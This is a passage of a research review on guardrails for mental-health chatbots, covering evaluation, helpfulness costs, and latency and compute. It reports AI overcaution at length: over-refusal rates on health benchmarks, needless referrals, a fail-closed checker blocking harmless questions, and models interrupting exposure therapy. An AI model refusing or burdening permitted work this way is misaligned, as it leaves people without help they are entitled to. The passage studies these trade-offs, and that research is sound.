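The best-documented example is *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test from the mental-health company Spring Health. A language model plays 100 different users, 90 of them with some level of suicide risk, and each user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. A second model judges whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. It reaches each verdict by answering a series of narrow questions, most of them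 yes or no, starting with those about the most serious faults, so a developer can see which question a chatbot failed on. Belli and colleagues estimate the cost at about $220 per chatbot, so a comparison with and without a guardrail would cost about $440, plus the cost of running the guardrail's own models.

VERA-MH scores only the text of the reply. Its scores would not reflect Ash's banner or Sona's telephone calls, but they would fully reflect a protocol's changes to the wording. VERA-MH is therefore well suited to testing protocol injection, but not to comparing whole products.

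*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate validation in which six clinicians rated 90 conversations from an earlier version of the test, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, well above the 0.43 in the experiment by Areias and colleagues. The narrow questions probably helped, as did training, regular feedback and the fact that all six clinicians worked for Spring Health. Agreement between GPT-4o as the judge and the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81.

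In 53% of their ratings on the relevant question, the clinicians said the chatbot had failed to find out whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. This was their most frequent serious complaint, and it supports the part of the protocol approach that directs the chatbot to ask for clarification.

The judge was less reliable on the most dangerous replies. It identified 77% to 85% of the cases that most clinicians had rated as having a high potential for harm, depending on which of four models was the judge. Clinicians found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic, and the users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the instructions in 36.5% of ratings. Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulation to make the users less repetitive.

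A judge that makes mistakes can still compare two versions of a chatbot, provided it makes the same mistakes on both. In that case:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Suppose the judge flags 80% of harmful replies and 5% of good ones. If a guardrail cut harmful replies from 30% to 10%, the share flagged would fall from 27.5% to 12.5%. That is a drop of 15 percentage points instead of 20, so the measurement would understate the benefit by a quarter but still show an improvement.

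The formula fails if the judge treats the two versions differently. A judge that gives too much credit for a hotline number would favor a guardrail that always adds one, even when the rest of the reply fits badly. The Llama judge that Lyu and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake and overlooked numbers that were there. Developers can also tune a chatbot to VERA-MH, since its users and questions are public.

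To catch such errors, clinicians should rate a random sample of replies from each version, including replies the judge has passed, without knowing which version produced them. If they read 100 passed replies from one version and find none harmful, the true share of harmful replies among those passed is probably below 3%. If they find several harmful replies from one version and none from the other, the judge's comparison can't be trusted.

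## The cost in helpfulness

Most of the evidence so far concerns people at risk. But most users are not at risk, and much of the help that an overly cautious guardrail blocks would have gone to them.

### Four ways to make a reply worse

A guardrail can block a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. It can also add an unnecessary referral, interrupt someone in the middle of a disclosure, or make a warm chatbot sound official.

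| Cost | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | A nurse asks which painkillers are dangerous together and gets a refusal | Share of harmless prompts refused |
| Needless referral | A user asks how to fall asleep faster, and the answer ends by recommending a therapist | Share of harmless exchanges that gain a referral |
| Interrupted disclosure | A crisis message appears while a user is describing a suicide attempt from years ago | Interviews, or whether users keep talking |
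| Flattened tone | A chatbot that has been chatty starts to sound like a leaflet | Raters' scores for rapport |

Most benchmarks count only blocked requests, so a guardrail that added a hotline number to every answer could get a perfect score. Lyu and colleagues also counted needless referrals. Areias and colleagues did not rate rapport in safe conversations, so a chatbot whose replies became stiff after a false alarm would not have lost points. None of these tests measured whether people kept confiding in the chatbot.

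### Five hundred borderline health questions

Lyu and colleagues tested their rule checker on 500 prompts from a benchmark of health questions that sound harmful but are meant to be harmless. Llama-3.3-70B answered each prompt once. The team ran the checker on the same 500 exchanges before and after revising its rules and the prompt that extracts the facts.

The revision was meant to make the checker more precise. It narrowed the definition of acute despair, so that "I can't take it anymore" no longer counted if it was about a breakup. It counted trouble in daily life only when linked to the person's mental state, and it included the clinicians' new rule on self-injury. On the messages the clinicians had labeled, the revision seemed to work. Among the 76 messages where the crisis check was not relevant, the number whose extracted facts signaled a crisis fell from 55 to 30. But misses rose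 by two among the 18 messages where the check was relevant.

On the 500 health questions, however, the checker blocked and replaced 80 replies (16.0%), up from 30 (6.0%). Another 364 replies gained a referral line, and only 56 passed unchanged.

The checker records the facts it extracts, so the team could find out why it blocked 50 more replies. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes. With the old rules and the facts from the reworded extraction prompt, the checker blocked 74 replies. The reworded prompt therefore accounts for 44 of the extra blocks and the new rules for six.

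The narrower definition of despair caused the problem. When asked whether a message showed acute despair, the model had often answered "no" with the old prompt, but with the new one it left the answer undetermined in 56 exchanges. The fail-closed default turned each of these into a "yes", so all 56 users would have received a crisis message. In the other 444 exchanges, the share of blocked replies fell from 6.5% to 5.4%.

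The same default produced 359 of the 364 referrals. When the model had not determined how distressed or impaired the person was, the program assumed the highest grade. The prompt did not specify whether a lack of evidence meant "none" or "undetermined". Adding a sentence to the prompt to clarify this might prevent many of these referrals, but the team has not tested that.

They calculated what two other policies would have done with the same facts. If the program had treated undetermined facts as showing no problem, it would have passed 471 replies unchanged, added a referral to 5 and replaced 24. If it had sent every exchange with an undetermined fact to a person, 431 of the 500 would have needed human review, and the checker would have blocked 13 of the remaining 69.

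The lenient policy looks far better here, but the prompts were chosen to be harmless, so any policy that intervenes less will look better. The result also depends on the kind of message, since the lenient policy would have changed only two outcomes on the 294 mental-health exchanges in the team's main sample. The default probably matters most for factual questions, which contain little evidence of how the person feels.

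A different default would not remove every false alarm either. Among 50 plainly harmless messages in the main sample, the checker blocked 22 replies and the LLM judge blocked 4. At least 20 of the checker's 22 blocks would also have happened under the lenient policy. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the layer they tested is not ready for users.

### What over-refusal benchmarks count

The 500 prompts came from a set of 31,920 in *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). To build the set, the team used a language model to rewrite 2,306 harmful requests into harmless versions that still sounded suspicious. They then kept the versions that at least four of seven guard models classified as harmless.

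That is a weak test of harmlessness. One prompt is a request for a way to alter the colors in skin images so that they support an "illusory melanocytic story", which could mean faking signs of a melanoma. Fifteen of the 30 models the team tested refused. The benchmark counts these refusals as errors, but some may have been right.

The hardest subset has about 1,000 prompts, each of which at least ten of the 30 models had refused. The table shows how often some of those models refused them.

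| Model | Self-harm prompts | All hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The refusal rates are high partly because the team selected prompts that these same models refuse, so they are a poor measure of how often ordinary users get a refusal. The differences between models are more informative, and they affect anyone who puts a guardrail around a model. GPT-5, as the response model, could refuse many borderline questions before the guardrail did anything.

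Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching for keywords, which can wrongly count a reply such as "I can't diagnose you, but these are the usual causes" as a refusal. An LLM judge separately scored whether each reply gave at least a partial answer. The GPT models had high rates of both keyword-detected refusals and at least partial answers, which suggests that many of the detected refusals contained some help. *OR-Bench* (2024), the general benchmark on which this one is modeled, had already called refusal "a false binary".

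Results also vary with the benchmark. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that several models refused far more of the harmless prompts in XSTest than in OR-Bench, so testing on only one may mislead a developer. According to Zhang and colleagues, there was a strong correlation (0.878) on OR-Bench between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless prompts. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.099) among 72 models that received instructions for a health-care robot. Those models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and some of the safest were among the least likely to refuse. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a safe model has to refuse many harmless requests.

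### Refusal rates in everyday traffic

Companies report far lower refusal rates for guardrails on live products. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a test on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* page describes the increase as not statistically significant.

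*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this rate as an 87% drop from the original. But in the paper's comparison of four systems, the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the drop about a third.

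The 16% rate for Lyu and colleagues' checker and the 0.05% rate for Claude's classifier don't show how much more cautious the checker is. The checker was tested on 500 borderline prompts, whereas nearly all of Claude's traffic has nothing to do with weapons. The 0.05% is also a share of all queries and includes any that the classifier was right to refuse.

An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a high rate in one field. If 1% of queries were about biology and all refusals were in that group, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology queries were refused. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none. The published rates do not separate refusals by the model from refusals by any classifier around it.

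The same problem arises when a support chatbot checks for suicide risk. People who are grieving, or who survived an attempt long ago, have good reason to talk about death even when they are not in danger. They may be a small share of users but trigger most of the false alarms, so an operator should report their false-alarm rate separately.

### How people react to an interruption

There is little evidence on users' reactions. The most detailed comes from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, with follow-up interviews of six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had ever encountered a refusal, which the study defined broadly enough to include a gentle change of subject.

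Some users reacted strongly. One, angry and sad that the chatbot would not continue, said, "I felt like I was losing a friend." When another remarked that alcohol was more tiring with age, the chatbot said it could not give medical advice and suggested a doctor. This user found the advice "infantilizing". A third was wary of the 988 line because a call might bring the police. One user switched to a different chatbot.

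Opinions could also change with time. The user who had felt the loss of a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to suggest help, and mentioned living ten minutes from a crisis center. In the survey, users and professionals rated the effects of example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). On average, they rated the effects as slightly harmful within the first hours (3.49) and roughly neutral in the longer term (4.07). The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are probably overrepresented.

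One user preferred blunt refusals because they were easy to recognize, and said that standard safety language mixed into a normal reply "pollutes the voice" of the chatbot. This counts against protocol injection, because an injected directive produces this kind of mixed reply. However, two users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused, and the directives by Areias and colleagues tell it to do this when a signal is unclear.

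Other accounts add less evidence than they seem to. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals are themselves harmful and quotes users who had to "fight with AI to get empathy". The quotations apparently come from *It happened to be the perfect thing*, an interview study of 19 users, most of whom were highly satisfied overall. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, notes that these users also wanted stronger guardrails.

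An interruption can also spoil treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for trauma, patients deliberately relive a frightening memory, and the distress is part of how the therapy works. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models on 250 exposure scenarios, with a panel of language models scoring the replies. It found that the models calmed patients when they should have let them continue, offered false reassurance and inserted crisis resources into controlled exercises. The study attributes these failures to the models' own training, but a guardrail that requires a crisis number whenever distress is high would cause the same interruption, even if the response model would have let the exercise continue.

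A needless referral is also easier to justify if needed referrals reliably lead to help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide go on to call. They tested 17 chatbots with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down help up to ten times. All 17 recommended help at the start, but they differed widely once the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 refusals on average, but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies during that phase. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after one refusal, but asked about safety every time.

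Of the 8,818 replies that urged users to seek help after they had refused, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Nepal and colleagues used no human participants, so they can't say which approach works best. Still, a protocol that only checks for a phone number would rate the tenth mention of the number as highly as the first. A better protocol would have the response model ask why the user doesn't want to call.

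### The dispute over defaults

A guardrail that can't tell whether someone is in danger has to assume one or the other. People who favor caution argue that it is better to annoy someone with an unneeded hotline number than to miss a crisis that could end in a death. They can cite *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), in which companion apps gave a crisis referral in only 5.4% of trials with a simulated user who had suicidal thoughts, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose models. Most of the professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed defended referrals, though one admitted that a bare phone number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

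The two clinicians who worked with Lyu and colleagues also chose caution when they kept the fail-closed default. The team had given them three options, and the default would have applied even if they had not answered.

The opposing argument is that false alarms drive away the people the protocol is meant to help. A user who learns that any mention of death brings up a hotline may stop mentioning death, and a detector can't catch what the user doesn't disclose. One professional in Tang and colleagues' study feared that a person who feels hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

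A calculation shows what the two sides would have to settle. No study has measured how many extra crises a fail-closed default catches, so take the checker's crisis facts before and after the revision as a stand-in for a cautious and a lenient setting. The cautious version caught 17 of 18 relevant messages and raised false alarms on 55 of 76 others. The lenient one caught 15 and raised 30. Caution therefore adds 11.1 percentage points of sensitivity and costs 32.9 points of specificity. If p is the share of messages that are risky, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, caution is worthwhile when:

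p × 0.111 × M > (1 − p) × 0.329 × F

| Share of messages that are risky | Extra crises caught per 10,000 messages | Extra false alarms per 10,000 messages | How many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 556 | 1,645 | 3 |
| 10% | 111 | 2,961 | 27 |
| 3.7% | 41 | 3,168 | 77 |
| 1% | 11 | 3,257 | 293 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the gain in sensitivity comes from two messages and the clinicians' labels are only a rough guide to danger. But the pattern holds for any pair of settings. A cautious default is much easier to justify for a crisis service, where half the messages may be risky, than for a general chatbot.

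Someone who considers a death thousands of times worse than an unwanted phone number would still choose caution in every row. That reasoning treats the two costs as separate, which is what the other side denies. Suppose that a share d of false alarms makes the user leave for good, and that a share r of those users later has a crisis in which the chatbot would have helped. If f is the annoyance of a false alarm, its full cost is:

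F = f + d × r × M

If one false alarm in 20 drives a user away, and one in ten of those users later has such a crisis, then every 200 false alarms cause one missed crisis. When 1% of messages are risky, the cautious setting raises 293 false alarms for each extra crisis it catches, so it causes about one and a half missed crises for each one it prevents. Raising M can't change that, because M applies equally to the missed crises the setting causes and those it prevents. When 3.7% of messages are risky, the cautious setting is still better if a miss is more than about 125 times as bad as the annoyance of a false alarm alone.

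The dispute is therefore largely about how many people stop confiding after a false alarm, which nobody has measured. The number may be small. In Glasner and colleagues' first group, most of the people counselors never reached kept using the chatbot after an alert. But these people had joined a study, their alerts came from a questionnaire rather than an interrupted conversation, and returning to a chatbot doesn't mean confiding in it again.

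A developer can set different defaults for different cases. If the guardrail can't determine how distressed someone is from a question about skin images, it can leave the reply unchanged. If it can't determine whether "I want to end it" refers to a marriage or the user's life, it can have the chatbot ask. An unnecessary question inconveniences the user less than a replaced reply, and the answer may resolve the ambiguity.

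Operators could also measure how much these safeguards reduce helpfulness. *Safety and User Experience*, a report on an exploratory trial of a mental-health chatbot, recommends testing each safety layer's effect separately. For ambiguous messages, an operator could randomly vary whether the clarifying question comes with a crisis number, then compare how many users answer the question, how many return the following week and how many later disclose a risk.

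## The cost in response time and computing

A guardrail makes the user wait longer and costs the operator more, even when it leaves a harmless reply unchanged. Areias and colleagues did not measure delay or computing cost, so any estimate for a guardrail like theirs must combine assumed speeds with measurements from other guardrails.

### The wait before a reply begins

The detector runs on every message and the verifier only on flagged ones, so:

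average added delay = detector time + share of messages flagged × verifier time

Suppose the detector takes 0.05 seconds and the verifier takes 2 seconds. In the earlier example at the Aegis rates, the detector flagged 10.8% of messages, so the average added delay is 0.05 + 0.108 × 2, or about 0.27 seconds.

The 0.27-second delay is an average. About nine messages in ten are delayed by 0.05 seconds, which is too short to notice, and the rest by 2.05 seconds. In that example, 990 of the 1,079 flagged messages were harmless, so false alarms cause most of the long delays. Some people, such as those who are grieving, may also face the long delay repeatedly, so an operator should report the delay for flagged messages separately from the average.

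Making the detector more sensitive also adds delay. If a lower threshold made it flag 30% of messages, the average delay would rise to 0.65 seconds, even if the verifier dismissed every extra flag.

An operator can shorten the wait by running the checks in parallel with the response model. The model starts an ordinary reply immediately, and the layer holds the text back until the checks finish. If the verifier confirms a flag, the layer discards the draft and requests a new one with the directive in the prompt. The table assumes the response model takes half a second to produce its first words.

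| Outcome | Share of messages | Added delay, checks first | Added delay, checks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 89.2% | 0.05 s | None |
| Flag dismissed | 8.3% | 2.05 s | 1.55 s |
| Flag confirmed | 2.5% | 2.05 s | 2.05 s |
| Average | | 0.27 s | 0.18 s |

The layer discards a draft on 2.5% of messages, which wastes little computing, but users with a confirmed flag wait as long as before. A chatbot with tools must also wait for the verdict before acting, because the layer can't undo an action such as a payment.

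### The wait for a finished reply

Checking the reply takes longer because the model has to write it first. Chatbots normally stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them. At 50 tokens a second, a 400-token reply takes 8 seconds to write, but the user starts reading almost immediately. If the layer checks the whole reply before showing any of it, the user waits 8 seconds plus the length of the check. With a 2-second verifier, the wait is 10 seconds, and each rewrite of the same length adds another 10, so a loop that allows three drafts could take half a minute.

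Shorter replies reduce this wait. In the invented example, the reply that asked whether the user was thinking of killing themselves that night had 26 words, or perhaps 35 tokens. The model would write that in under a second. A clinic could ask for short replies in its crisis protocol, hold back whole replies for checking only while a directive is active, and stream everything else.

### Checking the reply as it streams

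The alternative is to check each sentence as the model finishes it. *SentGuard* (2026) introduces such a guard and gives formulas for how long the user waits for the complete reply. N is the number of tokens in the reply, M the number of sentences, v the model's speed in tokens per second, and D the time for one check.

one check at the end: N ÷ v + D

a pause after every sentence: N ÷ v + M × D

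checks while the model writes on: N ÷ v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N ÷ (M × v)) + D

In the third formula, a check adds delay only if it takes longer than the model needs to write the next sentence. The last D is for the final sentence, when the model has nothing left to write. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check, and the average reply in its test has 160 tokens in 16 short pieces. The table gives the results of the three formulas for such a reply, generated at 50 tokens a second, with SentGuard and with a 2-second verifier. It also shows when the first text appears.

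| | SentGuard: first text | SentGuard: complete | 2-second verifier: first text | 2-second verifier: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 3.2 s | 3.2 s | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| Pause after every sentence | 0.2 s | 3.8 s | 2.2 s | 35.2 s |
| Checks while the model writes on | 0.2 s | 3.2 s | 2.2 s | 32.2 s |

A fast guard that works in parallel costs the user almost nothing, whereas a slow verifier is unusable sentence by sentence.

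*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that scores each token while the model writes the next. Each step takes 22 to 23 milliseconds, which hardly changes as the reply gets longer. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes only 20 milliseconds per token, so the guard would fall slightly behind and finish a 400-token reply about a second late. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a guard that is slower than the model mainly delays the start, after which text appears at the guard's pace. HaloGuard still checks more than 40 tokens a second, much faster than people read.

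A more serious drawback of streaming is that the layer can't change the tone or content of text the user has already seen. The Guard proxy that Kocoń and colleagues built for Polish models can check each sentence of a streamed reply, but it turns off its repair function in that mode and cuts the reply short if a check fails. If the fourth sentence of a reply to a suicidal user contains a drug dose, the user never sees the dose, but the reply stops abruptly after three sentences. The layer can then add a fixed message.

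A guard that checks each sentence can catch forbidden content as soon as it appears, but it can't detect that required content, such as a crisis number, is missing until the reply ends. A program can then add the number, but it can't do much about a reply that never addressed the subject.

### Deciding in a single pass

Reasoning guards are slow because they write their reasoning one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, which generates no text. It processes the user's request, the reply and any image in one pass and condenses them into a list of numbers. It compares that list with six reference points learned in training, two for safe content and four for harmful content, and returns the probability that the reply is harmful.

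On the same type of graphics card, ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds per verdict. GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning guard that writes about 238 tokens per verdict, took 10.12 seconds, about 150 times as long. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Test | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Model replies | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Model replies, text only | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| User prompts | 75.9 | 78.7 |
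| User prompts, text only | 77.8 | 78.7 |

ResponseGuard scores no lower than the other guard on replies and about a point lower on written prompts. It does worse on prompts with images, which matters little for a text chatbot. The two guards were trained on the same examples but started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Na also had the reasoning guard write out its reasoning several times for the same content and found that its verdict on text changed only 2.5% of the time. Na suggests that the verdict is largely determined before the guard writes any reasoning. But the result is also compatible with useful reasoning, since reliable reasoning should lead to the same conclusion each time.

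When ResponseGuard checked replies sentence by sentence, it stopped 95.0% of the harmful ones before they were complete, usually very early, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. But it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies. Frequent checks make this hard to avoid, because even a guard that wrongly flagged only 2% of sentences, with independent errors, would interrupt 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, of harmless 16-sentence replies. A support chatbot that interrupted more than a quarter of its harmless replies would be worse than one that made users wait, so a clinic would need a much stricter threshold for interrupting.

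ResponseGuard's probabilities are close to its actual accuracy, so it can also use them to choose which cases to send to a slower guard. Its error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% after the half with the least certain verdicts was set aside. However, sending half of all cases to a guard that takes 10 seconds would raise the average delay to about 5 seconds. To keep the average below 0.3 seconds, ResponseGuard could send only about 2% of cases.

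ResponseGuard also can't take a written policy as input, so a clinic that changed its rules would have to retrain it. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a system that is easier to update and protects AI agents from attacks such as prompt injection. It keeps the main model fixed and trains a small classifier, called a head, for each type of risk. The heads reach a decision in 45 to 57 milliseconds, and going from 5 heads to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds. A clinic could use this method to add a check for eating disorders without retraining the rest, though it would need labeled examples.

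The same model can also write out its reasoning later, for people who audit flagged cases. *Protect* (2025) describes a similar arrangement: the guard outputs its label first, so that the system can act on it, and then writes an explanation for the log. An explanation written after the label can't improve that label, but it gives the clinic a record without making the user wait.

### Shortening the reasoning

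The pass-gate has to apply whatever the clinic's policy says, and reasoning less to save time can do more harm here. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 82% of cases when it reasoned and in 64% when it didn't. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply custom policies without long reasoning, changed its verdict in only 36%. A verifier like DynaGuard-8B might keep enforcing a rule the clinic had dropped.

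Li, Zhao and Xiao's own guard, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), reasons without writing its reasoning down. An ordinary reasoning model turns its internal state into a word at each step, then processes that word to produce the next. LPG feeds the internal state straight back into the network for ten steps, four on what the user wants and six on which rules apply, then writes only a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3". To train LPG, the team had a second model write out full reasoning and taught LPG to match that model's internal state at the point where the verdict begins. Without this part of the training, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

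In the main test, LPG took 0.75 seconds on average and was right 84.5% of the time, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B took 8.4 seconds and was right 71.1% of the time. LPG was trained on data similar to the test data, which probably explains most of its lead in accuracy. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which only the way the guard reasons changes. The results are from DynaBench, a benchmark in which each text comes with about 14 rules on average.

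| Version | Accuracy | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.1% | Not given |
| Ten hidden steps | 72.2% | 0.87 s |
| A larger number of hidden steps | 73.5% | 1.34 s |
| Written reasoning | 73.1% | About 4.2 s |

Ten hidden steps keep about four-fifths of the benefit of written reasoning in about a fifth of the time, but the clinic loses the written explanation.

Another approach is to reason only when necessary. *SingGuard* (2026), also from Ant Group, introduces a text and image guard with three modes. In fast mode, it gives a label and the rule that applies. In slow mode, it goes through the policy rule by rule before it decides. In hybrid mode, it first labels the content safe or unsafe and, much like PL-Guard, calculates its confidence from the probabilities of the two words. If the confidence is above a threshold, it stops there. Otherwise it reasons as in slow mode and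 may change its verdict. The team applied reinforcement learning only to what came after the first label, to keep that label from swaying the reasoning.

| Mode | Time | F1 on user prompts | F1 on replies | Accuracy when the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 s | 87.4 | 87.7 | 72.0% |
| Hybrid | 0.67 s | 87.6 | 87.6 | 73.8% |
| Slow | 7.28 s | 87.9 | 87.0 | 74.2% |

With a standard policy, slow mode hardly improves on fast mode. When the policy changes, slow mode scores about two points higher than fast mode, and hybrid mode keeps most of that gain. Judging by the response times, hybrid mode seems to have used reasoning on only 3% or 4% of the test cases. As a pass-gate, it would probably use reasoning much more often, because it would receive only messages that a detector had flagged, and its average time would move closer to 7 seconds.

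Even slow mode is poor at enforcing new prohibitions. When a new rule banned content that the standard policy allowed, slow mode gave the right verdict only 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.2% in fast mode. A clinic with an unusual rule would have to test whether the verifier follows it.

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026) trained a guard model to decide for each policy whether it needs to reason. During training, they compared its verdicts on the same cases with and without reasoning. The guard earned 1.5 points when reasoning corrected a mistake and lost 1.25 when reasoning turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. If the verdict was right either way, it earned 1 point on a hard case and 0.8 on an easy one. Without this comparison, the guard soon learned to reason about everything.

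The team also timed other models on the same hardware, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model at three levels of reasoning effort. The scores are average F1.

| Model and mode | Time | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 2.6 s | 89.3 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 7.5 s | 90.3 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 11.6 s | 89.7 |
| Gemma-4-26b | 3.9 s | 90.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 8.1 s | 90.5 |
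| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 22.1 s | 90.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 63.0 s | 82.0 |

Choosing when to reason saves AdaGuard about a third of the time without reducing accuracy. But it still takes nearly three times as long as no reasoning, for a gain of one point. This may be partly because AdaGuard judges all the policies in a single answer. In a separate test, it used reasoning for 32% of policies. If those policies were spread at random, a message checked against five policies would need some reasoning 85% of the time. This is another reason to have the detector narrow down the policies first.

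Near the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used on and turned about 17% from right to wrong. Gpt-oss-safeguard did worse with more reasoning. At high effort, it took over a minute and scored 8.5 points lower than at low effort. Gemma-4-26b, a general-purpose model not trained as a guard, matched AdaGuard's best score in about half the time. It is much larger and needs more memory, but a clinic that already runs such a model could try it with a short prompt before training its own guard.

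### Computing costs in large deployments

Running checks in parallel hides the delay from the user, but the operator still has to supply the computing. The delay formula also works for computing, with the amount of computing in place of time. Suppose the detector uses 1% as much computing as an ordinary reply, and the verifier uses as much as the reply itself. If the detector flags 10.8% of messages, the layer adds 1% + 10.8%, or about 12%. In this example, the share of messages flagged affects the total far more than the detector's own computing does.

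OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. At 16%, it adds about 19% to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI uses the same internal reasoner to check images and Sora 2 videos step by step as they are generated, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing safety reasoning would need for a text chatbot.

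Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and the company reports that the newer version adds about 1%. Most of the reduction comes from a first stage that needs less computing. Small classifiers called probes use the activations that Claude already computes when it writes a reply, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier.

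A clinic is unlikely to get its costs that low, because a guardrail that has to work with any response model can't use probes. The expensive stage would also run more often, since users of a support chatbot talk about death and despair far more often than Claude's users ask about weapons. If a clinic runs Qwen3.5-27B on its own hardware and pays for GPT-5-chat only as the verifier, checking a flagged message could cost more than answering it.
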